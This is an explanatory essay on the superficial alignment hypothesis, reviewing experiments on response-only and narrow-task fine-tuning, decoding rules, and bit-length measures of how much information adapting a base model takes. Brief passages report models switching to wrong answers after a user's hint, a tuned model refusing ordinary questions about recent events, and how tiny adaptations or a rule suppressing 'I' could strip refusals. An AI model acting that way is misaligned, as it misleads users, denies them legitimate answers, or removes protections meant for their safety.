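The researchers checked two ways in which the training might still have taught the models to follow instructions. The chat template labels the speakers "user" and "assistant", which hints at how the model should behave, so they repeated the Llama experiment with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" and got a win rate of 41.8%. Some of LIMA's answers also begin by restating the question, which would let a model learn the link between question and answer from the response alone. GPT-4 found 99 such answers and rewrote them. OLMo still won 43.3% of its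 comparisons, although the result varied more between training runs than before.

### The response ranking test

If training on responses is enough, the base model must already connect questions with their answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested this directly. They took two instruction-response pairs from the Alpaca dataset at random and asked whether

P(response | instruction) > P(response′ | instruction),

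where response′ is the answer to the other instruction. They call this the response ranking capability. The Llama 2 base model ranked the right answer higher 80.4% of the time, and the LIMA-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Fine-tuning did nothing to improve the ranking.

A model that ignored the instruction would score 50%, because both pairs are random draws from the same dataset. The test probably understates what the models can do, since the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token, and a short wrong answer can score higher than a long right one just because it is shorter. But the test is also rather easy, because a random answer is usually about a different subject. A model could pass by giving a higher probability to text about tiramisu after a question about tiramisu, even if it couldn't tell a correct recipe from a bad one.

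Why, then, does the base model not simply answer? A ranking says nothing about absolute probabilities. Suppose that, after a request for a tiramisu recipe, the base model gives a particular recipe a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, an answer about tax law 10⁻⁶⁰, and a list of further requests 10⁻²⁰. It ranks the two answers correctly and will almost never produce either. If training makes every answer-like text 10³⁰ times more probable relative to everything else, the recipe comes out on top, and the training has taught nothing about which answer fits. In symbols, with x for the instruction and y for the response,

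P_tuned(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x) × g(y),

where g rewards text that looks like an answer and doesn't depend on x. Hewitt and colleagues don't fit this formula to their models, and real fine-tuning won't follow it exactly, but it captures their explanation. The mapping from instruction to answer is present, and its outputs are too improbable to appear.

Entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are as a story moves them around, shows a similar difference between having an ability and displaying it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised OLMo 2 models' scores on open-ended questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. Tuning did not improve scores on an implicit measure of the same ability, and the 1B model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

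Something similar may hold for reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) kept a base model's weights fixed and changed only how responses were sampled, favouring whole responses to which the model already gave a high probability. On single attempts, this matched or sometimes beat a leading reinforcement learning method. A 2026 follow-up with the same main title improves the sampling and describes post-training as concentrating probability on good lines of reasoning that the base model already allowed. Drawing out this reasoning through sampling alone takes much more computation per answer.

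### Replications with other models and other text

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently ran the response-only experiment on four newer base models and three datasets, and had three students rate the answers. The students found 87% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers acceptable when it was trained on only LIMA's responses, compared with 93% after normal fine-tuning and 5% for the base model.

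Including the instructions in training still helped. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, the Llama 3.1 8B base model met 36% of them, compared with 69% after training on Alpaca responses alone and 77% after training on the instructions as well. One request was for physics questions, each followed by its keywords in brackets, with semicolons between the keywords. The response-only model wrote physics questions with keywords, but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. This is roughly what one would expect if pretraining supplies the general link between request and answer and paired examples sharpen it.

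An and colleagues also mixed refusals into the training responses without the harmful requests that had prompted them, so the models had to infer when to refuse. Gemma 2 9B, trained on Alpaca responses with 500 refusals added, refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 92% when trained on paired examples. The paper describes the response-only refusal rates as approaching the normal ones, but this description fits several of the other models less well. With the same number of refusals, Mistral 7B refused between 39% and 49% of harmful requests, depending on the dataset, compared with 69% to 89% after paired training. Llama 3.1 8B trained on LIMA's responses refused more harmful requests than its normally trained counterpart (85% compared with 77%), but it also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous (29% compared with 13%). Many of the refusals named the kind of harm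 involved, which gave the models some information about when to refuse.

The training responses don't even have to be answers. An and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 news excerpts, and GPT-4 rated its replies 3.24 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for the base model and 3.70 for the model trained on LIMA's responses. However, GPT-4o had first rewritten the excerpts in a friendly assistant's tone. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) show in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* how much such rewriting could matter. They split 80,000 web texts in half, had a tuned model write a new second half for each, and fine-tuned base models on the results. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

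| Training text | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Original web text | 3.82 | 3.57 |
| Continued by Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.59 | not reported |
| Continued by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.93 | not reported |
| Continued by GPT-4 Turbo | 5.12 | 7.29 |
| Official tuned version | 6.27 | 6.84 |

Further training on ordinary web text didn't produce instruction following, but training on the same articles with continuations written by a tuned model did, so fine-tuning alone isn't enough. A chatbot's prose evidently differs from other prose in ways that a base model associates with answering people, even when the text is a news article that doesn't respond to a question. GPT-4, the judge, might favour text in its own style, but training on 10,000 continuations written by Anthropic's Claude 3 models still raised Mistral's score to between 6.45 and 6.87. These experiments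 are weaker evidence about pretraining than the response-only results on LIMA, whose answers were written by people, because some of the improvement comes from the post-training of the models that wrote the continuations.

### Training on one narrow task

Response-only training still exposes a model to the full variety of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed that variety in their second experiment. They restored the instructions but fine-tuned each base model on a single kind of task, such as writing a poem with a given title, and then gave it many other kinds of tasks.

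The model trained on poems mostly didn't answer unrelated questions in verse. When asked how the US states got their names, four of the five specialized Llama models attempted an explanation in ordinary prose or a list, and only the chess model responded with a game. The answers weren't always good. One listed Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes and said Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent.

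Both models still showed traces of their training. The recipe model opened its answer with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists it had learned from. The maths model tended to end answers on any subject with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions did to mark the final result. Hewitt and colleagues compared the maths model's responses to different instructions and found that it kept to the style of its training data on questions that closely resembled the training problems, and wrote fairly normal answers to the rest.

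Chess is the exception. Its score of 2.1% is no better than the base model's, and nearly every output was a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves, so the model learns an almost fixed opening that rules out other kinds of response. Another possible reason, which they did not test, is that a chess input consists of two players' ratings, whereas the inputs for the other four tasks are requests or questions in words. Even training on poems teaches a little instruction following, since the user names a thing and the response supplies it, but training on chess does not.

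The win rates may also make narrow training look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the number of passes through each dataset by testing general performance on 56 separate prompts. A developer who wanted the best poetry model might stop training at a different point and get a worse general assistant.

Later work suggests that a style learned from a narrow task can spread to other requests. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three already post-trained models on 9,600 factual questions with short answers. Their typical response to general instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, and a request for a letter produced a single sentence. Both the different starting point and the data may matter. A short factual question looks much more like an ordinary request than "Write a poem called" does, so a model may be less likely to treat it as a special case. *The Inherent Limits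 of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) varied the instruction-tuning tasks and found that a model consistently did better on a test task when the training tasks were more similar to it. It seems that almost any narrow task can teach general instruction following, but doing a given task well depends on training on similar tasks.

### Three rules

A tuned model changes few tokens, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that the right changes could still be hard to find. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and finding the other 5% could still require most of what makes the strong program strong. To show that simple changes can be enough, the researchers wrote a set of rules by hand and combined it with the base model:

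P_new(w | x) = P_base(w | x) × P_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The rules give each token a score, and adding s to the score multiplies the token's weight by eˢ.

The first rule raises the score of the end-of-response token by 15/250 for every token written. After 100 tokens, this makes stopping about 400 times more likely relative to other tokens. Without this rule, a base model keeps writing. The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts at every step. It lowers the scores of the symbols that make up the chat template, which base models like to repeat, and of words such as "I" and "should", which they often use to dodge the question. It slightly raises the scores of list markers, headings, line breaks and the exclamation mark. The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every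 token already used in the response, making each about a fifth as likely. Hewitt found that base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it.

With all three rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on maths or poems. Removing the stopping rule cut the win rate to 10.4%, removing the repetition rule to 14.3%, and removing the word changes to 16.3%. The drop without the repetition rule is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that greedy decoding with a repetition penalty accounts for much of URIAL's performance.

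None of the rules depends on what the user asked for. They apply fixed adjustments based at most on how many tokens have been generated and which ones have appeared, so everything in an answer that is relevant to the question must come from the base model. This is cleaner evidence than any fine-tuning experiment can give, because fine-tuning changes billions of weights in ways nobody can fully inspect. But it is only an existence proof. Hewitt doubts that narrow fine-tuning teaches a model these particular rules, and the people who wrote them knew what a good answer looks like and had seen the base model fail. Hewitt also admits that the answers "aren't amazing", and their win rate of 24.4% is far from parity.

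The rules also show that the win rate has little to do with values. The second rule makes the word "I" about 150 times less likely. Nearly all of Llama 2 7B Chat's refusals begin with "I", so the rule would presumably make refusals rarer while raising the helpfulness score. Hewitt and colleagues did not measure refusals, honesty or any similar behavior. They do recommend testing a model tuned for one task as thoroughly as a general chatbot, since users may be able to use it as one.

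### Bad habits that arrive with the chat format

Other behaviours can also appear without training aimed at them. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how often a hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B", makes a model switch to a wrong option on a multiple-choice question it can answer correctly. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 general assistant examples, none containing such a hint. In the chat format, the model then switched to the wrong option after a hint at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 coding examples instead had nearly the same effect.

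Most of the base models often switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint when the question came as plain text, and the parts of the network responsible were already in place before post-training. In the chat format, most base models rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so hints could change few correct answers to wrong ones. Putting eight ordinary chat exchanges in the prompt, with no training, raised the rate at which the Llama base model chose the hinted wrong answer from 22% to 69% on questions where a tuned model chooses it.

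One weakness of the comparison is that the models trained on 200 examples answered only about half of the questions correctly without a hint, while the fully trained model answered 73% correctly. The same mechanism also played only a modest part in flattery and agreement outside multiple-choice tests. The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, and Meta's own tuned model was less susceptible to hints than another model built on the same base. A small dataset can therefore bring out a tendency that its makers didn't want and its examples didn't show, but the rest of post-training partly determines how strong that tendency becomes.

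## How much information it takes to adapt a base model

The experiments described so far involve small changes that are hard to compare, such as 1,000 training examples, a prompt of 1,011 tokens, a new output layer and three hand-written rules. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure such changes in bits. They treat each adaptation as a computer program with access to a model's weights, and look for the shortest program that reaches a given score. Their version of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that pretraining makes such programs short for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

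### The length of the shortest program

A task T consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S that grades an output for a given input. In grade-school maths, the inputs are word problems and the outputs are written answers. If the problem asks for the total of three apples and two oranges, S gives "five" a 1 and a wrong answer a 0.

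The score of a program P is its average grade on inputs x drawn from p:

score(P) = E[ S(x, P(x)) ].

For maths problems, this is simply accuracy. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

The program must contain everything it uses. To solve 90% of the problems from scratch, it would have to be able to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so C(T, 90%) is presumably very large. The conditional version gives the program a model's weights, θ, at no cost:

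C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that a model contains about a task as the number of bits it saves:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T, δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits reaches the score δ. If the shortest program for 70% accuracy were 4,000 bits long, the model would be adaptable at that score with b = 5,000 but not with b = 3,000. The hypothesis is then that, for a relatively small b and a relatively high δ, a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest.

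These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a particular string. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't apply directly to tasks, because a task can have infinitely many inputs and a program can do well on it without being perfect. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity or task complexity in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. If somebody finds a 5,000-bit program that scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits, though a much shorter program may exist.

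### Turning prompts, data and weights into programs

In the experiments, each program is a Python script plus any file of text or weights it loads. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds, one for each of the usual arguments that adaptation is superficial.

Prompt programs store a few solved examples and put them before each new question. One version, modelled on URIAL, also explains the task. Data programs store between 8 and 32,768 training examples, or the full training set, fine-tune the model on them, and then use it to answer the questions.

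Parameter programs store changes to the weights that an earlier training run has already worked out. Most use LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + AB.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains almost 17 million numbers, but the thinnest possible A and B contain only 8,192 between them. Each trained number takes 16 bits. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how thin the matrices can be and how precisely it needs to store their entries.

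Text takes less space because the program can use the model to compress it. With a technique called arithmetic coding, the compressed length is approximately

length in bits ≈ −Σ log₂ P(token | preceding tokens).

A token takes one bit to encode if the model gives it a probability of 50%, and about 0.014 bits if the probability is 99%. A routine maths solution takes up very little space because the model gives most of its tokens a high probability. The total size in bits is the number of tokens multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, which Zhou and colleagues tracked during LIMA's training. A data program decodes one batch of examples, trains the model on it, and then uses the updated model to decode the next. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated the compressed sizes from the model's probabilities, which is faster than writing the compressed files.

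The program's length excludes Python and its libraries, including the library that runs the language model. It also excludes the work of finding the program, so the length of a LoRA program includes its final weights but not the 395,000 maths examples used to train them. Running time doesn't count either. These exclusions are normal in algorithmic information theory, but they mean that a low bit count doesn't show that adaptation is easy or needs little data or compute, because a short program can still be very hard to find.

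A task's complexity also depends on the programming language, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that changing the language alters it by at most a constant that is the same for every task. This constant hardly matters for a program of millions of bits but could matter a lot for one of a few thousand.

### How many bits the tests required

The researchers used SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B, all of which have public training data. For most experiments, they took the weights from the end of the first stage of training, before the later stages that concentrate on selected material. They tested maths with GSM8K. They scored English-to-French translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The third test was IFEval, in which requests come with rules that a computer can check, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas.

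For each model and test, they plotted score against program length and kept a program only if no other program was at least as short and scored at least as high. The table shows some points on the resulting curves.

| Base model | Test | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
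| OLMo 3 7B | GSM8K | about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| OLMo 3 7B | IFEval | about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

With an empty prompt, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A 545-byte program, about 90 words of plain text, raised OLMo 3 32B's score by more than 40 percentage points. Raising it another 6 points took about 275 times as many bits.

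Even 4,358 bits overstates how much information the model needs from the program. Most of the shortest programs on the curves are prompts, and for a prompt program the script alone takes up 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program is one of these, its prompt takes up only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. That is too little to teach arithmetic, which is good evidence that OLMo 3 32B could already solve most of the problems and mainly needed to be shown what kind of answer to write.

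Of the three kinds of program on these curves, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, small datasets at middle lengths, and stored weight changes at the longest. Stored weight changes could hardly compete at short lengths because the LoRA script alone takes up 8,376 bits. Using a larger base model raised scores more than using a longer program did. OLMo 3 32B scored higher with a 4,358-bit program than OLMo 3 7B did with a 5-million-bit one.

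Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining methods to get more out of each bit. Their program stored a small dataset and a few trained numbers that controlled how strongly each batch changed each layer. It didn't improve on the earlier programs. They leave open whether the curves are already close to the true minimum or this particular idea was bad.

The figure for SmolLM3 is almost certainly far above the minimum. The model has about 3 billion weights of 16 bits each, or roughly 50 billion bits, so the program that reached the plateau was apparently a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The researchers put the entire GSM8K training set at 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the same training run should produce essentially the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The abstract's claim that strong performance can require gigabytes is therefore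 true of the programs they found, but it is weak evidence of how much information the task requires.

### What post-training does to the curve

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With OLMo 3 7B, the best scores they could reach from random weights were 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval. Even meaningless text can satisfy some IFEval instructions, such as avoiding commas. After pretraining, the best scores were 67.6% on GSM8K and 68.5% on IFEval.

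Post-training raised the best scores further. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved scores, whereas OLMo 3 7B had needed millions of bits before it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training "surfaces" what a model learned earlier, in the sense that a short program can then reach a high score that pretraining made possible.

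The post-training of both models included training data for both tests, a confound they acknowledge in a footnote. SmolLM3's data contained synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set and exercises based on IFEval's rules. A model that has just been trained for a test needs little further help with it, so the flat curves may reflect training for these tests rather than a general effect of post-training.

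The paper also plots the curves for translation and for e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. These are useful controls because neither task appears in the paper's description of the post-training data, but the researchers give no numbers for these curves and don't discuss whether they flatten to the same degree. The controls may also be imperfect, because post-training datasets this large (150 gigabytes for SmolLM3 and 180 gigabytes for OLMo 3 7B) could easily contain similar tasks.

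A second confound is that both models were trained further between pretraining and post-training, SmolLM3 on another 3.2 trillion tokens and OLMo 3 7B on another 150 billion. The comparison seems to run from the end of pretraining to the finished model, so some of the change credited to post-training may come from this intermediate training.

There is also a problem of interpretation. A shorter program doesn't mean that less information was necessary, because post-training may have moved the information into the weights. One way to adapt a base model is to rebuild the tuned model's weights from the base model's and then run the tuned model's short program. It follows that, for the same target score,

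bits needed to turn θ_base into θ_tuned ≥ C(T, δ | θ_base) − C(T, δ | θ_tuned) − constant.

If the true complexities were 5 million bits before post-training and 10,000 after, post-training must have added almost 5 million bits of information to the weights. The measured lengths are only upper bounds, so their difference isn't a reliable estimate of that amount. Even so, the curves would flatten in much the same way whether post-training had uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one.

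### Thirteen trained numbers

Other research suggests that much shorter weight changes may exist. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a version of LoRA called TinyLoRA. It uses the update

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and the matrices P are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and many weight matrices can share the same ones. A program can recompute U, Σ and V from the model and regenerate the random matrices from a seed, so the only trained information it has to store is v.

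Morris and colleagues trained 13 such numbers, or 208 bits (26 bytes), in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

They suggest this is because the two methods require a model to absorb different amounts of information. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce every token of an example solution, including wording unrelated to the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and the reward only marks each as right or wrong. Ten attempts at a problem therefore supply at most ten bits of useful feedback. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite this work, but they trained their programs with supervised methods, so their curves could be well above the minimum.

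The 26-byte figure doesn't include the code, which would probably take several thousand bits. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had also already been through post-training, so the result fits the flat curves of tuned models better than any claim about base models. In another table, Morris and colleagues list an untrained GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model, taken from an earlier team's evaluation. From that baseline, the 13 numbers added less than 4 points, which suggests that much of the original 15-point gain came from the prompt or the answer format. The gains were larger on harder problems, though. The model's average over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, compared with 55.2% when reinforcement learning updated all 7.6 billion weights. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

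### Replies to earlier work

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their framework to answer three earlier papers. Raghavendra and colleagues had argued against the hypothesis because performance keeps improving as a model trains on more examples, when it should level off after a few. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that some scores may require more information than others. Their definition therefore includes the target score δ, since a model can be easy to adapt to a score of 72% but hard to adapt to 95%.

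This is reasonable, but it accommodates the criticism more than it refutes it. Even with their longest programs, Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't get OLMo 3 32B much above 78.4%. SmolLM3, which is less than a tenth of the size, reached 82.8% after its full training. Later training evidently achieved something that their adaptations of a much stronger base model did not, which is roughly what the critics had said.

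The second reply concerns *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which compressed the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's. For each weight, it kept only whether post-training had raised or lowered it. Every weight in a matrix then moves up or down by the same amount, α, which starts as the average size of the change in that matrix. A short calibration adjusts α to bring the compressed model's outputs closer to the tuned model's.

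Although this compression discards nearly all the detail, Llama 2 7B Chat still scored 20.2% on GSM8K, compared with 22.7% before compression and 13.6% for the base model. Its MT-Bench score fell only from 6.56 to 6.47. Liu and colleagues found similarly small losses across 17 tuned models, and see this as a sign that fine-tuning adds relatively little new information.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that one bit per weight is still a lot. For SmolLM3 it comes to 3 billion bits, about 100 times the size of the GSM8K training set. If those 30 million bits of data are enough to reproduce a fine-tuned model, BitDelta overstates the information that fine-tuning adds, although Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that it "understates" it. Liu and colleagues' intuition would then be stronger than BitDelta's measurement suggests. The factor of 100 doesn't apply to Llama 2 Chat, whose post-training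 used far more data than a set of maths problems.

BitDelta also shows why the shape of a weight change doesn't reliably indicate how much information it contains. When Liu and colleagues approximated the same Llama 2 change with thin matrices like those in LoRA, GSM8K accuracy fell to 11.8%, below the base model. Post-training had changed the weights in more directions than thin matrices can capture. A data program can reproduce such a change from relatively little text, because the training procedure spreads the change across those directions.

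The third reply is to Chen and colleagues, who found that a new output layer recovered only part of the improvement from maths tuning and concluded that the tuning isn't wholly superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of OLMo 3 7B and found that the resulting program was neither short nor accurate relative to their curve. They see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a change to the last layer can bring it out.

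Vergara-Browne and colleagues are right that the output layer is an odd boundary for what counts as superficial. Llama 2 7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, or some 2 billion bits, while a prompt of a few hundred bits can affect every layer of computation. But their experiment doesn't quite test Chen and colleagues' method, because they describe fine-tuning the layer for the task, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs to imitate a tuned model. The two papers also had different aims. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used short programs to show how little information it takes to get a good score, while Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much of what a particular tuned model had learned was a matter of choosing words.

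### Whether the new definition is the same hypothesis

The definition has no thresholds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose a value of b or δ that counts as superficial, so they report the whole curve. That is sensible for measurement, but it leaves open what result would confirm the hypothesis. A reader could accept 72.2% from 545 bytes as confirmation or require 95%.

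The evidence is also one-sided, because experiments can support the claim for a given task but can't refute it. Finding a short program puts an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, but a search that finds no short program may simply have missed it. This is a weakness in a proposal meant to settle a dispute, although any definition based on shortest programs would probably share it.

The claim also applies only to tasks that would be complex without the model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't measure that complexity. For grade-school maths, they would need the shortest program that solves the task without the model. For the same reason, they can't calculate I(T, δ; θ), which they suggest could one day help to measure how much easier releasing a model's weights makes a dangerous task.

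It is safe to assume that maths and translation have high complexity, but this is more doubtful for IFEval. Its grader checks only whether a response obeys the rules, not whether it makes sense. A conventional script could probably recognize many of the rules by keyword and print filler text that satisfies them. Such a script might run to tens of kilobytes, far less than the 3.1 megabytes that OLMo 3 7B needed. If so, IFEval is not a complex task in the paper's sense, and it provides little evidence about the helpful answers that LIMA and URIAL were meant to produce.

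The biggest change is to the claim itself. Zhou and colleagues described what each stage of training does, whereas the new claim is only that a short adaptation exists. It doesn't imply that actual post-training is equivalent to that short adaptation, or that the adaptation affects only style. A program of very few bits could make a model answer dangerous requests it used to refuse, or switch it from one character to another, and such changes could have very large consequences.

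The new version is closer to the original than the critics' reading is in one respect, because a target score defines precisely what it means to tune a model "sufficiently". But a critic who denies that post-training teaches only format can accept all the numbers on the curves and keep that view.

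## Abilities and knowledge that post-training adds

Raghavendra and colleagues argue that post-training does more than teach a format. In their experiments, a hundred examples were enough to teach the format, but thousands more kept improving the model's reasoning. Fine-tuned models could also learn facts that postdated their pretraining data. Other researchers have trained models to reason at length with a thousand examples. Others doubt that even reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked.

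### Scores keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on one kind of task at a time: grade-school maths, questions that chain two facts together, coding, or instructions with constraints a program can check. They increased the number of training examples in steps, starting from 100, and tested each model on a benchmark for the same kind of task. The scores roughly followed a power law,

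P = a × D^(1/b),

where P is the percentage correct, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task.

For Llama 3 8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The fitted curve gives about 35% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 (the measured score was 46.5%) and 62% after the full 7,500. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b), or about 1.35. The same increase multiplies Mistral 7B's maths score by 1.59 but Llama 3 8B's coding score by only 1.10, so how much additional data helps depends heavily on the model and the task.

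The formula can't hold for every number of examples, because it predicts a score of zero with none and a perfect score at about 280,000. Within the range tested, though, it partly supports both sides of the argument. The first 100 examples take Llama 3 8B more than halfway to its final maths score, but the other 7,400 add about 27 points, which is a lot if the user needs correct answers.

Better base models also stayed ahead throughout. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the fitted curve for Llama 3 70B rises from 53% at 100 maths examples to 86% at 7,500, while the curve for the 8B model rises from 34% to 62%, so the larger model gains slightly more from the same data. To check whether GSM8K's test questions had leaked into pretraining, the researchers also ran the 8B models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, and found a similar trend.

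### Format errors and reasoning errors

The rise could still come from better formatting, so Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama 3 gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples, and the full training set. GPT-4o labelled each answer for formatting mistakes and faulty reasoning, and also labelled answers to maths problems for arithmetic slips. One answer could have several labels.

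Formatting mistakes fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling. The total number of mistakes also correlated more closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in maths and 0.99 on the chained questions) than with formatting errors (0.93 and 0.83). Those correlations add little, because they rest on only four amounts of training data, and any two quantities that fall during training will correlate. The error counts are better evidence that training taught more than format, because many more solutions became correct after formatting mistakes had levelled off.

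This also helps to explain why GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's maths answers to those of the far more accurate maths-tuned model. GPT-4o was rewarding the part of the task that a model learns first.

It is less clear that the additional examples taught the model to reason. A model that chooses the right operation 60% of the time will make reasoning errors the other 40%, and training may only make the right choice more frequent. Raghavendra and colleagues write that models either improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They tested every model without examples in the prompt, so the results don't show how well the base model could have done with a good prompt or repeated attempts. The reply that a higher score may require more information also doesn't settle whether the model learned to reason.

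### A hundred news events

The claim that knowledge comes from pretraining is easier to test, because researchers can use facts that postdate pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For one event, the direct question was which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step question was the name of that artist's father.

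They compared the base model with a version fine-tuned to recall a relevant fact and then reason from it in steps. The fine-tuning used older material that included none of the news events. The researchers then gave both models the news in several ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model received the news | Base model: direct / two-step | Reasoning-tuned model: direct / two-step |
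|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 / 12 | 32 / 27 |
| Further pretraining on the event text | 35 / 16 | 34 / 39 |
| Fine-tuning on questions about the events | 65 / 37 | 81 / 55 |
| The relevant event placed in the prompt | 49 / 34 | 86 / 71 |

Fine-tuning clearly added knowledge. After it, both models did much better on the two-step questions, which were not in the fine-tuning data. The scores on the direct questions partly reflect memorization, because those questions were in the data.

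The researchers conclude that training a model to reason also makes it better at absorbing new facts, but this is doubtful for fine-tuning. On the two-step questions, fine-tuning on the news raised the base model's score by 25 points and the reasoning-tuned model's by 28, a very small difference on a test of 100 questions. Most of the reasoning-tuned model's lead existed before it learned anything about the events. Since it had seen no more news than the base model at that point, that earlier lead must have come from better use of what it already knew or from better guessing.

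With the event in the prompt, the difference was much larger: 22 points for the base model and 44 for the reasoning-tuned one. Because the new knowledge was in the prompt and not in the weights, this result measures how well the models use a text. Some of that skill comes from ordinary assistant training. A copy of the base model tuned on LIMA's data scored 48% on the two-step questions with the event in its prompt, which closes 14 points of the 37-point gap between the base model and the reasoning-tuned one.

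Even after the models learned the facts, the base model often invented details about the events, though the reasoning-tuned model did so less often. The researchers also tried Meta's official tuned version, but it refused to answer questions about events after its cutoff. Attempts to train away the refusals damaged its behaviour in other ways, so in that respect heavy post-training made new facts harder to add.

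These results refute only the stronger version of the hypothesis, in which all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. A hundred news items add very little to what a model learns from trillions of tokens, and it would have been very surprising if further training could not store a fact. The original claim is about where an ordinary assistant's knowledge comes from. Testing it would require measuring how much of that knowledge the developers' own post-training supplied.

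### Long reasoning from a thousand examples

Soon after reasoning models appeared, two teams reported that about a thousand examples could produce one. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 maths problems with long worked solutions, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 questions, mostly in maths and science, with reasoning written by a Google model. Both teams applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. They call it their base model, but Alibaba had already post-trained it.

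The table gives accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that are easier on average.

| Training added to a 32B Qwen model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | Ye and colleagues |
| NuminaMath solutions | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts, written by DeepSeek R1 | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | Ye and colleagues |
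| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | Ye and colleagues |
| None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
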